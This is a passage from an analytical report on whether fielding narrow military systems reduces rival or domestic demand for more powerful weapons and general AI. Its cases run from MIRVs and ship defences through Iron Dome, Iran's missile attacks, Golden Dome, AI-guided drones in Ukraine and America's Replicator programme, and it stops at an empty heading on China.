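There are good reasons to think MIRVs would have been developed anyway. Krepon cites a history by Ron Tammen, which found that the idea of putting MIRVs on Minuteman dated from 1962–63, before Galosh, and was meant to cover more targets cheaply. In 1969 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that a missile can swamp a defence by scattering several warheads around one target, so aiming each warhead separately is useful mainly for hitting many targets.

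In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), Krepon concludes that the main causes of MIRVing were the growth of Soviet forces and the American desire to be able to destroy them. The Soviet Union was building 200 to 300 new missiles a year during the treaty negotiations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* adds that arms control hastened MIRVs. A separate 1972 agreement limited the number of missiles but not the number of warheads, so each side had a reason to put more warheads on each missile.

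American defences explain even less of the Soviet build-up. The Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVs two years after the treaty, and Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin, in a chapter of the book by Krepon and colleagues, put the desire to match the United States first among Soviet motives.

The Soviet Galosh missile defence probably made MIRVs easier to justify and may have brought them forward, but it was not the main cause. If it had been, American demand for MIRVs should have fallen after the 1972 ABM Treaty limited Soviet defences. The case also doesn't support the claim that fielding a limited system reduces a country's own demand for more powerful ones, since the United States built Safeguard and MIRVs at the same time. However, Safeguard was too weak to show what a government with a good defence would have done.

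The new Soviet warheads then alarmed Washington, partly because American intelligence overestimated their accuracy, which was much harder to judge than the number of missiles. It estimated that the improved versions of the late 1970s would typically land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets. Podvig found from Soviet records that the true figure was 350 to 400 metres, which made them much less dangerous to American silos. Fear of these missiles helped produce two new American missiles and eventually President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a much more ambitious missile defence. Moscow responded with work on advanced missiles and anti-satellite weapons.

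### Automatic defences at sea

The US Navy has used automatic defences since 1980, when it put the Phalanx gun into service. Phalanx is a ship's last defence, with a range of about a mile. One radar searches for approaching objects, and a computer works out from their speed and course whether they threaten the ship. As the gun fires, a second radar tracks both the most dangerous object and the stream of bullets, so the computer can correct the aim until the target breaks up. The crew decides when to switch on the automatic mode but doesn't have to approve each burst.

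Aegis, which entered service in 1983 on the cruiser *Ticonderoga*, defends a much larger area. Its radar can track more than a hundred objects at once, and its computers match them with the ship's missiles. The crew sets rules in advance, based on features such as speed, height and direction, and chooses how much to automate. In the most automatic mode, Aegis fires at anything that fits the rules unless someone stops it.

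The threat of large missile salvoes came before these systems. Egyptian boats sank an Israeli destroyer with Soviet-made missiles in 1967, and the US Navy wanted Aegis because it expected Soviet forces to fire many missiles at once.

Speed is another way to beat an automatic defence. A missile flying just above the waves may come into a ship's view only about 25 kilometres away. From there it takes 83 seconds to arrive at 300 metres per second, or 33 seconds at 750 metres per second. The Soviet Union deployed the Moskit, which flies at roughly the higher speed, in the early 1980s, but had started work on it before Phalanx or Aegis was in service. Fulco's *US-China-Russia Hypersonic Weapons Race Accelerates* describes the current race between the three countries to build hypersonic missiles. Fast missiles are useful against many kinds of target, so ship defences are at most part of the reason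 for building them.

Automatic ship defence has therefore not visibly reduced the competition in missiles over four decades, though it didn't start it. Attackers and defenders have mostly responded with better weapons of the same general kind. A gun that protects one ship gives a rival little reason to fear for its nuclear forces. Aegis is different because the Navy later adapted it to stop ballistic missiles, the kind of growth Semenov had worried about. In 2020 an Aegis destroyer shot down a target built to imitate an intercontinental ballistic missile.

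### Iron Dome and the pressure to escalate

Israel has used Iron Dome against short-range rockets since 2011. Its radar tracks each rocket, and its computer predicts where the rocket will land. Iron Dome normally fires only at rockets heading for places worth protecting, so the official success rates count only those rockets. *The Israel–Iran War*, from the BESA Center, an Israeli research institute, puts the usual rate at 90 per cent.

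Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, disputed the early figures. He studied videos of interceptions in 2012 and 2014 and argued that most interceptors approached from the side or behind, angles from which they were unlikely to destroy the warhead. He put the true success rate at 10 per cent or lower. Supporters of the system replied that casualties and damage were too low for that to be right. But shelters and warning sirens also kept casualties down, and outsiders don't have the radar data that would settle the question.

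Israeli officials credited Iron Dome with giving them time and letting them avoid a ground invasion of Gaza in November 2012. Fewer deaths meant less public demand for an invasion. Israel had invaded in 2008–09, before it had Iron Dome. With the system, it stayed out in 2012 and 2021 but invaded in 2014 and 2023. Iron Dome could not counter the tunnels that were a major reason for the 2014 invasion, or the Hamas gunmen who crossed the border in 2023 and killed about 1,200 people.

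The counterclaim is that Iron Dome prolonged the conflict by making it bearable, which let Israeli leaders put off a political settlement. Both claims may be true, since low casualties could have made an invasion less urgent in the short term and also reduced the pressure for a settlement over the years. Both are hard to test because the conflict is much older than Iron Dome and has many other causes.

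Evidence about the pressure to build is less encouraging. Palestinian groups fired about 4,500 rockets and mortar shells in 50 days in 2014, and more than 4,000 rockets in 11 days in 2021. Larger salvoes are a natural response to a defence with limited interceptors, though the groups also had seven more years to build up their stocks. Israel has kept building too, and in June 2026 it upgraded Iron Dome to cope with drone swarms and very rapid barrages, according to Israel National News' *Major upgrade boosts Iron Dome's ability to counter UAV swarms* (2026).

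### Iran's missiles, 2024–2026

Iran's attacks tested Israel's longer-range defences, mainly Arrow and David's Sling, along with American systems. In April 2024, Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles, 30 cruise missiles and 170 drones at Israel. Only about nine ballistic missiles got through, and FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) reports that this poor result encouraged Iran to change its strategy. The defences may deserve only part of the credit, because American officials said that about half of Iran's missiles failed in flight. Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time* accepts that figure as possible for the April attack.

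Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and in 12 days Iran launched 574 ballistic missiles and 1,084 drones, according to *Shielded by Fire* (2025), from the Washington think tank JINSA. INSS's *The Israel–Iran War* gave an early estimate of 95 per cent for the interception rate against ballistic missiles. Israel's defence ministry later put the rate at 86 per cent, as Binnie reported in *Israeli MoD says 86% of Iranian ballistic missiles were intercepted*.

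The defences became less effective during the war, which the average does not show. The share of missiles getting through rose from 8 per cent in the first six days to 16 per cent in the second half of the war, according to JINSA data in *WSJ*, The Yeshiva World's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Iran had begun to use more advanced missiles and to launch them from more places.

Something similar happened in the 2026 war. The Jerusalem Post, citing JINSA, reported that only 3 per cent of the missiles fired at Israel in the first two weeks hit populated areas, but that the rate rose to about 27 per cent between 13 and 22 March. Most of the increase came from cluster warheads, which scatter small bombs. Israel was reportedly letting some of these missiles through to save interceptors, and Iran fired more of them once it noticed.

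A given interception rate also protects less as warheads get more powerful. The BESA Center points out that Iranian missiles did far more damage than Hamas's rockets had because their warheads were much heavier, even though Israel stopped nearly the same share of them. Against nuclear warheads, the same rate would be far too low. A defence with an independent 86 per cent chance of stopping each of 20 missiles would stop all 20 only about 5 per cent of the time. A good but imperfect defence can therefore make a more powerful warhead more attractive to an attacker.

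It isn't clear whether Iran's leaders reasoned this way. In May 2024, an adviser to the supreme leader said Iran would have to change its nuclear doctrine if Israel threatened its existence, but he was talking about Israeli attacks, not Israeli interceptors.

By April 2026, the United States had used more than 1,200 Patriot interceptors, each costing over $4 million, against missiles and drones that were often far cheaper. This favours the attacker by Jervis's measure of relative cost. *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause* (Crissy, 2026) cites a New York Times report that fear of running out of interceptors was one reason President Trump shelved plans for a major escalation in July. Eran Ortal, a retired Israeli general, told Crissy that nobody can know whether the shortage was decisive.

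If the shortage did matter, interceptors had the opposite effect to the one Israeli officials described in 2012, because a full stock made it easier to keep fighting and a shrinking one encouraged restraint. Either way, the evidence is about the pressure to go to war. The shortage has increased demand for interceptors, but it doesn't show whether leaders with plenty of them would want stronger weapons less.

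### Golden Dome

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and built a small defence against long-range missiles. In January 2025, President Trump ordered a far larger one, now called Golden Dome, to defend against missiles from any country, including Russia and China. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes the current two-stage plan. By 2028, the Pentagon wants to link existing systems to stop attacks by smaller states and surprise strikes on American leaders. The second stage, due by 2035, would add new technologies such as directed-energy weapons. The general in charge expects to spend $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates that everything Trump ordered would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

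This resembles Sentinel, a modest system that McNamara justified by citing a weaker enemy while the Joint Chiefs hoped to expand it. Russian and Chinese planners have the same reason as Semenov to prepare for the larger version, especially because new missiles take years to build.

*The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) argues that even a defence that doesn't work will lead rivals to add warheads and develop weapons that can evade or attack it. Its best evidence is from 2018, when President Putin presented several new nuclear delivery systems as a direct response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Putin had other reasons to show off new weapons, and blaming the United States was convenient, much as Galosh had been convenient for supporters of MIRVs. But Russia did build weapons designed to get past missile defences, and it would have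 had less need for them if those defences hadn't existed. Since the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons lapsed in February 2026, Russia has also been free to put more warheads on its existing missiles.

Congress may keep Golden Dome small. In November 2026, Senate appropriators proposed cutting the programme's $17 billion request (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The programme's deputy director said work was continuing with money from 2026 (DefenseScoop, 2026, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*).

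Golden Dome's orbital interceptors are its most contested part and would also rely most on automation. They would have only a few minutes to hit missiles, while the missiles' engines were still burning. Lamb and Grego expect the interceptors to make crises faster, more automated and more prone to mistakes. The interceptors could also make the Pentagon want better software to distinguish an attack from a test or a satellite launch. In that case, Golden Dome would add to the pressure for more capable AI, even though its purpose is defensive.

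## Autonomous drones in the war in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the largest test so far of narrow military AI in combat. When Russia invaded in February 2022, both armies started with drones that a person steered by radio. By 2026 both were using large numbers of drones that could finish an attack without human help, and Russia had probably used some that chose their own targets.

### From radio control to onboard vision

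The most common attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft that carries explosives and sends video to its pilot's goggles. It lets a few soldiers hit a vehicle or trench precisely from kilometres away. It needs very little computing power, because the pilot recognises the target and steers. But the pilot needs a radio link, and both armies learned to jam it with radio noise. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, quotes Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who joined a Ukrainian FPV team in late 2024 and left six months later "a bit disillusioned", partly because jamming was so effective.

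A fibre-optic drone avoids radio jamming by sending video and receiving the pilot's commands through a thin glass fibre that it unwinds as it flies. It therefore needs no more AI than a radio drone, but the fibre's weight reduces the amount of explosive it can carry. Russia used these drones, along with glide bombs and larger strike drones, in a long campaign against Ukrainian supply lines in 2025. ISW, an American institute that follows the war, thinks the campaign probably helped Russia advance near Pokrovsk. A Ukrainian soldier quoted by ISW said that drone attacks on one road had forced his side to bring up supplies on foot.

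Another way is to let the drone finish the attack by itself. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) explains how Russia did this with the Molniya, a foam and plywood aircraft that reached the front in 2024. The operator picks out a target on the video, and software on the drone then follows it as a moving shape that stands out from its background, steering towards it even if jamming cuts the link. The software can't tell a tank from a lorry and doesn't need to. The earliest version of the aircraft reportedly cost about $300.

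Ukraine began putting AI guidance on large numbers of FPV drones in 2025 and on longer-range "middle-strike" drones in 2026, according to Axe. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Ukrainian developers had retrained publicly available models on data from the front. The software typically takes over for the last few hundred metres, according to Litnarovych (2026). Longer-range drones also have to navigate when jamming blocks satellite navigation. Euromaidan Press (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones do this by matching camera images of roads, rivers and terrain with stored satellite images.

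Russia's V2U is an attack drone with a range of 40 to 60 kilometres. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile network modems. Those from October and November had none, so there was no signal to jam, but nobody could call the drone off. Each V2U carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer made for robots, which reportedly runs an object-recognition model called YOLOv5 to search for targets and choose among them. Bondar concludes that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous weapon, and that it has kept using it despite civilian casualties.

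### Coordinated groups

Drones that coordinate with each other would let one person manage many of them and force a defence to deal with several at once. They would also need more capable software to divide up tasks and adjust to losses. Since 2021, the Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted a design in which a larger aircraft directs up to ten small drones. Bondar found no evidence that anyone had fielded it, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

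V2Us seem to fly in groups and coordinate using visual markings. Yet Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang wrote in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (August 2026) that nobody had fielded a fully autonomous swarm. Both accounts can be true if the drones in a swarm have to divide up work and not just fly together.

Ukraine is also trying to coordinate its defences. Defense One's *Thanks largely to robots, Ukraine is now talking about winning* (2026) quotes Davyd Aloian, deputy secretary of the country's National Security and Defence Council, on a planned network of sensors and interceptor drones. He expects that one day "only like 10 guys" will approve interceptions and the interceptors will do the rest automatically.

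### How often the drones hit

Most figures on accuracy come from people with a product to sell or a side in the war. Those in Breaking Defense come from an earlier study by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to Ukraine's government who now works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Two manufacturers gave figures for their products to Defense One and Aviation Week. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* includes a Russian estimate for the Hornet, an American-made middle-strike drone that Ukraine uses.

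| Weapon | Hit rate without onboard guidance | Hit rate with it | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian drones | 10–20% | 70–80% | Bondar, 2025 |
| Drones with the TFL-1 guidance module | Not given | Four times as high as without it | The Fourth Law, which makes the module |
| Guided munitions with Hivemind software | Under 5% when jamming blocks GPS | 75% or more | Shield AI, which makes the software |
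| Hornet | Not given | Above 80% | A Russian Telegram channel that studies Ukrainian drones |

These sources may differ on whether a hit means reaching the target or destroying it, and on whether the rate includes drones lost on the way. ChinaTalk's *Trump's Pivot to Putin* mentioned a hit rate above 80 per cent for Ukraine's cheap precision weapons in February 2025, before AI guidance was common, which is hard to reconcile with Bondar's 10–20 per cent. Still, all three comparisons show a large improvement, and the Russian channel had no obvious reason to exaggerate a Ukrainian weapon's performance.

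Some users have been less impressed. A Ukrainian pilot told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting software his unit had tested was "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with moving vehicles. CEPA, another Washington think tank, reported that trees confused the software, that it sometimes mistook glinting puddles for vehicles, and that simpler fibre-optic drones still dominated the battlefield.

AI guidance has since become routine on at least one type of drone, the Hornet. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most with AI guidance and targeting. Outsiders can confirm far fewer successes. Analysts identified 130 strikes by middle-range drones on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026, according to RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research institute. That count predates the three months of Hornet use, and analysts probably see only some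 of the strikes.

Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in September 2026 that drones carried out more than 95 per cent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Their share of casualties may differ from their share of strikes. On the Ukrainian side, the electronic warfare specialist Serhiy Beskrestnov attributed 70 per cent of injuries near Pokrovsk in 2025 to FPV attacks along roads, using data from a medical facility he didn't name. Neither figure separates drones with AI guidance from those without it.

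### Better drones, larger orders

If onboard guidance raises the hit rate from 15 to 75 per cent, an army needs one or two drones per hit instead of six or seven. With a fixed number of targets, it could order about a fifth as many drones, but Ukraine has instead greatly increased its orders.

*Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reported in October that the ministry had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as by the same point in 2025, and that deliveries had risen almost 3.7-fold. President Zelensky said in July that Ukraine was producing 10 million drones a year and that he wanted to double this with foreign support (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* estimates 8 to 9 million FPV drones for 2026, roughly consistent with Zelensky's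 total. Ukraine also makes about 300 long-range drones a day and aims for 1,000 (Militarnyi, 2026, *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia*).

Ukraine is fighting for its survival against a larger army and has never had enough weapons, so it would probably have bought more of anything that worked. This growth therefore doesn't prove that drones created new demand. The number of drones also forced Russia to change its assaults, which used to involve groups of 30 to 50 soldiers, RBC-Ukraine reports. Smaller groups are harder to find and take more drones per soldier to stop.

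Ukraine's success with one kind of drone has also led it to want other kinds of machines. Fedorov has called for an "Army of Robots". Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (December 2026) reported that a Ukrainian brigade had tested AI navigation on a ground robot during a combat mission, which it described as a world first.

Drones have not replaced more advanced weapons, either. Ukraine was still pressing the United States for advanced Patriot missiles in the spring of 2026, even though it was intercepting about 90 per cent of the drones and missiles in some Russian barrages. Interceptor drones that can catch slow attack drones cannot stop ballistic missiles, so they do not remove the need for Patriots.

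All this is demand for more weapons with narrow jobs. It says little about whether either army wants AI that is more general.

### AI for intelligence and command

Drones most clearly create a need for more AI through the video they record. Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, according to a Ukrainian deputy defence minister in 2024 (cited by Kempkey and colleagues). The drones make that software more useful, but it is machine vision built for the purpose, not a general model.

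Processing text and sound is closer to what frontier models do. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI was replacing 99 per cent of the human labour of extracting intelligence from text and sound, although Ukraine's military used AI only partially elsewhere. Defense One reports that Ukraine also uses AI in "decision aids at the highest levels". These could be anything from mapping software to a frontier model, so this is only weak evidence of demand for general AI.

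Some analysts think the war makes demand for more powerful AI inevitable. The Hudson Institute argues that to win future wars, the United States and its allies will need networks and data-processing systems as well as drones, so that they can command forces faster than the enemy. This is a recommendation about what armies should want, and specialised software could meet most of it.

Russia provides better evidence, because its government has published its plans. Bondar finds that Russia is adapting open-weight models, which anyone can download, for government and military use rather than competing at the frontier. These models include Llama from the United States, Mistral from France, and Qwen and DeepSeek from China. In April 2025, President Putin called for domestically produced AI in automated command systems. In February 2026, he set up a commission on AI whose members include the defence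 minister and the head of the FSB security service. Its tasks include creating Russian language models and the computing centres to run them.

Russian leaders became more interested in general AI while their narrow systems were succeeding, which counts against the claim that fielding narrow systems reduces a state's own demand for more powerful ones. However, Bondar doesn't show that the drones caused this interest. Russia adopted its national AI strategy in 2019, well before the full-scale invasion, and the commission's work covers the economy as well as defence.

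Russia's absence from the frontier race is also weak evidence that drones satisfied its demand for military AI. Sanctions have limited its supply of advanced chips, and many of its engineers have left. Under its strategy, Russia aims to increase national computing capacity from 0.073 to 1 exaflop (a billion billion operations a second) by 2030. If that refers to the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, the target equals the capacity of about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which first went on sale in 2022. With so little computing power, Russia could strongly want AGI and still have no realistic way to build it.

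At the front, simple systems have often been enough. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones but only 400 Lancets, which are more sophisticated and cost around $50,000 each. Bondar thinks expensive systems struggle to compete with cheap ones that are reliable enough. Makers and users don't always want more autonomy, either. *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes a source close to the manufacturer who said that the Bumblebee is "intentionally built to not be fully autonomous". Its AI suggests targets, and a person chooses one.

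### Could the war speed up competition elsewhere?

Kempkey and colleagues are concerned with what smaller wars do to rivalry between great powers. They define a non-great-power conflict as any war that isn't between great powers, so the war in Ukraine counts even though Russia is one. They use two models of how such a conflict could lead to a war between great powers. The first follows a single conflict as it escalates:

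risk = rate of smaller conflicts × share that draw in great powers × share that escalate × (1 − share that leaders defuse)

The second is about the general state of relations between great powers:

risk = instability effect × usual rate of great-power crises × share of crises that become wars

The instability effect is a multiplier on the yearly risk of war between great powers, and a value of 1 means smaller conflicts make no difference. Suppose, using invented numbers, that great powers have a serious crisis once every 20 years on average and that one crisis in ten becomes a war. The yearly risk of war is then 0.5 per cent. If smaller conflicts raised the multiplier to 1.2, the risk would be 0.6 per cent. Kempkey and colleagues don't estimate the multiplier. They judge only whether it is likely to rise, and say they are confident about the direction but not the size.

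Military AI enters through the second model, in three stages:

1. **Testing.** Armies develop AI weapons faster in a real war than on a test range. The evidence is good, and includes Avengers, the Nvidia computers in Russia's Lancets, and development cycles that have shrunk from years to months.
2. **Diffusion.** The weapons and lessons spread. By one estimate, 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russia's drones come from China. North Korea has promised as many as 12,000 workers for a Russian drone factory, and lessons from Iranian drones used in Ukraine have fed into weapons for the Houthis and Hezbollah.
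3. **New demand.** Other armed forces see what works and feel pressure to match it. Kempkey and colleagues cite a 2025 commentary which found that militaries elsewhere had moved money into autonomous weapons, defences against drones, and AI for command.

The first two stages rest mostly on data, though some of the numbers are officials' claims or rough estimates. The origin of the components is also less clear than the 80 per cent figure suggests. Bondar examined 705 AI-related parts from Russian drones that Ukraine had recovered. American companies had made more than half of them, and Chinese companies less than 9 per cent. This can be consistent with the 80 per cent figure because she counted only sensors, processors and memory, and listed them by the location of the manufacturer's headquarters. China is the main route by which Western chips reach Russia.

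The third stage depends more on judgement. Spending on drones rose after they proved effective in Ukraine, but Kempkey and colleagues concede that much of it may have little to do with any particular war. The Hornet is a more direct example. Ukraine has used it since the spring of 2025, and American soldiers began training on it in May 2026, according to Militarnyi's *American Hornet*. Aeronaut Media reports that American forces also tested it that spring in the Philippines, against targets that imitated Chinese amphibious vehicles. Within about a year of its first use against Russia, the Hornet had become part of preparations for a war with China. But the United States already wanted such weapons, and had started its Replicator programme for cheap autonomous systems in 2023.

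The final link, from more competition to a greater risk of war, is the least certain. Kempkey and colleagues argue that AI might raise the risk by favouring the attacker or leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis, and that past arms races have been most dangerous between established rivals. But they also note that drones in Ukraine seem to have favoured the defender by making massed armoured attacks ruinously expensive, that this may not be an arms race, as Scharre argues, and that arms races don't reliably cause wars. They conclude that the competition will probably intensify, but that the added risk of war is "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest".

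Kempkey and colleagues' argument is only partly about whether narrow systems reduce pressure to build stronger ones. The obvious response for a rival that sees cheap drones succeed is to buy cheap drones and defences against them. The spending on AI for command is the only sign that the war might also make rivals want more general systems. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that smaller wars could push armies to deploy poorly controlled AI in a hurry, but they call this their most speculative argument and don't try to model it.

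### Different chips, money and people

There is a good case that progress in drones doesn't contribute to frontier models. Jamming can cut a drone off from a data centre, so it has to carry its own computer, which must be small and light and use little power. Bondar notes that these processors differ fundamentally from the hardware in AI data centres.

The models differ even more in size. The standard versions of YOLOv5 have between about 2 million and 87 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model mentioned earlier, has 671 billion. Training the largest standard YOLOv5 on its usual set of 118,000 images takes very roughly 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, about 1/500 of the level at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would start to regulate training.

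Drone development also relies on mostly different people and money from frontier AI. Volunteers in garages designed the Molniya drone, and the Russian government paid for mass production only after it had seen the drone work at the front. The volunteers' skills are in airframes, cameras and fitting existing software onto cheap parts, which would be of little use to a company training a frontier model.

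Drones and frontier AI development are not entirely separate. Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, owns the company that makes the Hornet drone. Snake Island Institute's *Defense Tech Monthly* (2026) also reported in March that the price of optical fibre had risen by 650 per cent as drones and data centres competed for it. Demand from drones would therefore make AI data centres slightly more expensive to build, which would slow frontier development if it had any effect.

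Drones can also destroy data centres. According to the Kyiv Independent, a third data centre belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company represented on Putin's AI commission, shut down after a reported drone attack. Attacks like this could slow Russia's work on general AI, much as Hendrycks and colleagues imagine states sabotaging each other's projects, but they wouldn't make Russia's leaders want general AI any less.

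Spending on the war might reach frontier developers through software for intelligence and command, where general models are most useful. So far, Russia has largely avoided paying for such models by downloading open-weight ones, and Ukraine has retrained public models for its drones. An army that does this benefits from frontier research without funding the next model. The United States military buys access to frontier models directly, which helps fund later ones.

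## American autonomous weapons and China's response

To American military planners, an "offset" is a plan to make up for an enemy's numbers with better technology. The first offset, in the 1950s, relied on nuclear weapons, and the second produced precision weapons such as Assault Breaker. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced a third in November 2014. By then, China and Russia had accurate long-range missiles that could keep American ships and aircraft at a distance. Hagel wanted to regain the lead with newer technology, including robots and autonomous systems.

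China's response to the Third Offset and a later drone programme called Replicator is the best available test of how a rival reacts to American military AI. Chinese leaders could build similar weapons or seek more capable or more general AI. Only the second response would count directly against the rival-demand version of the claim, though building similar weapons would still be part of an arms race.

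### How Chinese writers read the Third Offset

Chinese researchers wrote hundreds of papers about the Third Offset in about its first two years. *A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy* (Fan, 2017) sorts their views into three groups. Some thought the strategy was a trap to draw China and Russia into a competition that would favour the United States. Others thought it was a hoax to hide American weaknesses. The third group took it at face value, as an attempt to keep a technological lead. Fan Gaoyue, a retired senior colonel, had been a chief specialist at the Academy of Military Science of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. He thought the strategy reflected American anxiety about relative decline.

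Fan believed that the second offset had helped to ruin the Soviet economy and that China had learned from this. He expected China to avoid the trap by developing the technologies it needed most instead of matching each American step, and to invest in aerospace, cyberspace, unmanned systems and undersea warfare. He called this approach asymmetric, but his list overlaps heavily with his summary of American priorities, which included space, undersea technology and automated weapons. He did not mention general AI.

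Elsa Kania saw signs of a more ambitious response in a 2017 report for CNAS. Since the 1990s, the PLA had concentrated on "trump card" weapons that exploit weak points in American battle networks. Kania thought it might be starting to compete in innovation, seeking a decisive edge in technologies where the United States had no secure lead. That would be closer to responding with more powerful systems.

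The most systematic evidence comes from *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of 140 Chinese articles published between 1988 and 2022. It covers every article in China's largest academic database with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. Most of the writers were officers, defence engineers, policy analysts or academics. The first article, in 1988, was already a call for China to feel some urgency about American software for military decisions. Interest stayed low until 2015 and 2016, when it grew quickly after Hagel's announcement.

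Many of the articles describe American progress as both a threat and a model to copy. Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, wrote in 2017 that the Third Offset was meant to widen America's lead and that China "urgently needs to catch up". A few writers were more cautious. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that reforms based on a vague idea of AI's potential could damage the PLA's modernisation.

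The timing fits another cause just as well. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. AlphaGo had no military purpose, but the most cited of the 140 articles is about how it worked and what it could mean for war. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA National Defence University, who co-wrote that article, wrote elsewhere that a country that fell behind in AI might never catch up, as it slowly could in older military technologies. The annual counts are too small, and the two events too close together, to separate their effects.

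The study's selection of articles may also exaggerate the growth. Chinese defence doctrine had begun to describe war as moving from an "informatized" stage to an "intelligentized" one, which gave writers a new reason to put "intelligent" in their titles. The 140 articles don't represent the PLA's official position, and people who choose to write about military AI usually believe in it.

Even so, the articles suggest that an announcement can alarm a rival before any weapons exist. In 2015 and 2016, the Third Offset consisted mostly of speeches, research plans and new concepts. A country that hopes to reassure its rival by fielding only narrow systems might lose that chance when it announces them.

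### Replicator and precise mass

In August 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems in the air, on land and at sea within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest. The systems had to be "attritable", which Brookings (2025) explained as cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them. The Pentagon put about $500 million into the programme in fiscal 2024, according to The Washington Times (2024).

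Hicks presented Replicator as an answer to China's greater numbers of ships, missiles and people. She wanted China's leaders to consider the risks of an attack each day and decide against it. In 2024, Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, described a plan to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. In this form of deterrence by denial, the drones would delay the invasion for about a month while other American forces arrived.

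Michael Horowitz, who worked at the Pentagon when Replicator began, calls the idea behind such plans "precise mass". Armies used to choose between a few accurate, expensive weapons and many cheap, inaccurate ones. In *Battles of Precise Mass* (2024), he argues that commercial sensors, chips and software have made accuracy cheap, so an army can now have many accurate weapons.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defender has $1 billion to spend and the invading fleet can shoot down 400 weapons. The money would buy 500 missiles at $2 million each or 10,000 drones at $100,000 each, so 100 missiles or 9,600 drones would get past the fleet's defences. If 80 per cent of those missiles or 20 per cent of those drones hit a ship, there would be 80 missile hits or 1,920 drone hits. Drones carry smaller warheads, but they would still do more damage in total unless each missile hit did at least as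 much damage as 24 drone hits.

Taiwan suits this approach because an invader's ships would have to cross at least about 130 kilometres of open water, where sensors could find them. But many of the cheapest drones can't fly that far, so the defender needs enough of them close by before the fighting starts. China can also make cheap drones in very large numbers, which gives it an obvious way to respond to precise mass in kind without AGI.

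Replicator ended up with far fewer drones than planned. In December 2024, Aditi Kumar, deputy director of the Pentagon office running the programme, said it was in good shape to deliver multiple thousands within eight months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Replicator ‘on Track’ to Field Thousands of Cheap Drones Within Months*. By the deadline, officials spoke of hundreds. The exact number is classified, but WTMA (2025) reports that a Congressional Research Service review also found that only hundreds had been fielded. *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) quotes T.S. Allen, the programme's former director, as saying that the goal had been on track when he left a few months earlier. Officials told MeriTalk that thousands more drones were on contract.

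Responsible Statecraft summarises Wall Street Journal reporting on what went wrong. Some systems were unreliable, and others were too expensive or slow to make in large numbers. A few existed only as concepts when the Pentagon chose them. The Pentagon also struggled to buy software that could direct attacks by large numbers of different drones.

The software problem suggests that buying cheap drones can increase demand for better AI. Ten drones of one type need little coordination, but thousands of several types are useful only if someone can direct them. Buying the drones therefore made the Pentagon want more capable software. That software would still have a single military function, so this is weak evidence of demand for general AI.

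The Pentagon did not scale back its ambitions after the shortfall. It moved the original Replicator programme to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the office at the centre of its fiscal 2027 drone request. A second phase, which it had announced in September 2024, covers defences against small drones. Supporters told The Washington Times (2025) that Replicator's main achievement was changing how the Pentagon buys new weapons.

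We can learn little about deterrence from a few hundred drones. China hasn't invaded Taiwan since Replicator began, but it hadn't invaded before then either. Chinese planners don't know how many drones the United States has fielded. This secrecy may make them more cautious about attacking, but it also means they have no firm evidence that the American programme is small or narrow.

### What China built

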